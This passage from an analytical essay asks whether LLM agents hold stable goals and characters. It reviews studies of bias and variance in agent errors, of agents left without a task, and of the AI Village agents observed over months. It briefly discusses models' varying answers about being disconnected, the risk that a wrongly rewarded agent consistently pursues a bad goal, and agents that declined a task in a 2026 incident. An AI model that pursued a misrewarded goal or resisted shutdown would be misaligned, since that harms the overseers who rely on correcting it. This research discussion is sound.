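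In one experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate, step by step, a program that looks for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues interpret this to mean that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to carry out a long series of steps towards it. On that interpretation, the larger networks had a better grasp of the goal even though their errors were more incoherent.

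Low variance doesn't prove that a model has a goal either, since one that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question may have learned a false fact.

We could tell an unstable goal from unreliable skills by looking at what an agent does after something goes wrong. If we tell the support agent that its order number doesn't exist, it should check the number and try again if it still wants to settle the claim. We could see whether it does this by reading the logs of the runs or by introducing the same obstacle into each run, but not by comparing final results.

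Some of the study's evidence bears more directly on goals. When asked about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer in nearly every run. Open-ended safety questions like this have no correct answer from which to measure bias, so Hägele and colleagues converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measured how much these varied. The variation increased with the length of the reasoning. Such variation suggests that the models had no settled position, although answers can differ in detail and still recommend the same thing.

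Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks with clear targets, and believe the models' training had not rewarded the wrong thing in any important way. They worry that if developers do reward the wrong thing, bias would come to dominate as models improve. Their results therefore don't rule out an agent that consistently pursues a bad goal.

They also report a survey in which one group of people ranked humans, organisations, other beings and AI models by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less coherent. These rankings are only impressions, and someone with many projects may look less coherent than someone with one, even if she pursues each steadily.

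### Agents without a task

We can see whether an agent chooses the same kind of activity each time it runs, even if it has no assigned task and so no errors to measure. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told agents that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. He ran six models three times each. He reports temperatures for only some of them, all between 0 and 0.2. Each run had ten cycles, and the agent's final response in one cycle became a note to itself in the next. The agents could also store memories and send messages to a human operator.

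Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. Some agents gave themselves a project and worked on it, some experimented on their own thinking, and some philosophised about their own nature.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
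| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one run, o3 took up ant navigation as a topic, designed an algorithm based on it, wrote a program to test the algorithm and then checked its code for mistakes. Nobody had asked for this project, but o3 kept to it through most of the ten cycles. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by sending the operator a message, but it began by rereading its description of itself.

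A model that chose among the three patterns at random would have a one in nine chance of choosing the same one in all three runs. The chance that at least three of six such models would do so is about 2%, so the differences between models are probably real. But three runs per model are too few to show that some models adopt a single pattern "deterministically", as Szeider says. A model that philosophised 80% of the time would still do so in all three runs about half the time. The low temperatures also made repetition more likely, and Szeider derived the three patterns from the same runs that he sorted into them.

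The agents chose their own projects, so these results may interest someone who thinks an agent has to originate its own goals. However, the instructions called each one an autonomous agent "designed for continuous exploration", which suggests what sort of project to choose. Szeider attributes the patterns to the models' training and does not claim that the agents are self-aware.

After the tenth cycle, he had each of the six models continue each of the 18 histories and rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (like a mature human's). Grok 4 gave itself an average of 1 when it continued its own histories and 9.3 when it continued Claude Sonnet 4's. GPT-5 gave itself only 3.7 when it continued those same Sonnet histories. The ratings are poor evidence about experience, but they suggest that an agent's description of itself depends on both its weights and the history it continues.

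### Agents observed for months

The AI Village, run by the organisation AI Digest, gives agents much more time and freedom. Each agent has its own computer and access to the internet and a shared group chat, according to AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* The organisers set a new goal, such as raising money for charity, every one to four weeks. The agents pursued 16 goals in the first nine months, and the project has hosted 19 models.

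The organisers came to recognise individual agents by their habits. AI Digest's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* calls their characters "unmistakable" after five months. Gemini 3 Pro was prone to strange solutions. When asked to empty its inbox, it archived every email at once, and during a game of chess it seemed to believe that a human was operating its computer and needed coffee. Tekofsky's *The AI Village in Numbers*, a review of the first 24 weeks, found that Anthropic's models tended to be best at getting things done, while OpenAI's stood out on measures of linguistic style.

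These habits lasted while the goals changed, which most experiments can't show. In this the agents resemble Fleeson's students, who varied from hour to hour but remained recognisable by their weekly averages. But we can't tell how much of an agent's character comes from its model. The agents keep their own memory files, which they regularly summarise and reread, so an early accident could become a lasting habit. They also talk to each other, and the organisers know which model they are watching. Some agents in Tekofsky's review had run for 286 hours and others for only two, so some had far more time to show a character.

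A better test would be to start ten copies of one model, each with an empty memory, in ten separate villages. If all ten developed the same habits, the model would be the likely source. If they developed ten different characters that then stayed the same for months, the memory files would be a better explanation, and each character would belong more to the whole system than to its weights.

In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, some agents took part and others declined, though all had been given the same task. We can't tell why, because the case was uncontrolled. The agents may have sampled different tokens, received different information or influenced one another, and we don't know what any of them would have done in a second run.

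To find out, researchers would have to restart each agent many times from just before its decision, with the same messages in its context. As with the clerks in the two shops, this would show whether a few agents declined almost every time because of something in their separate histories, or whether every agent occasionally declined by chance.
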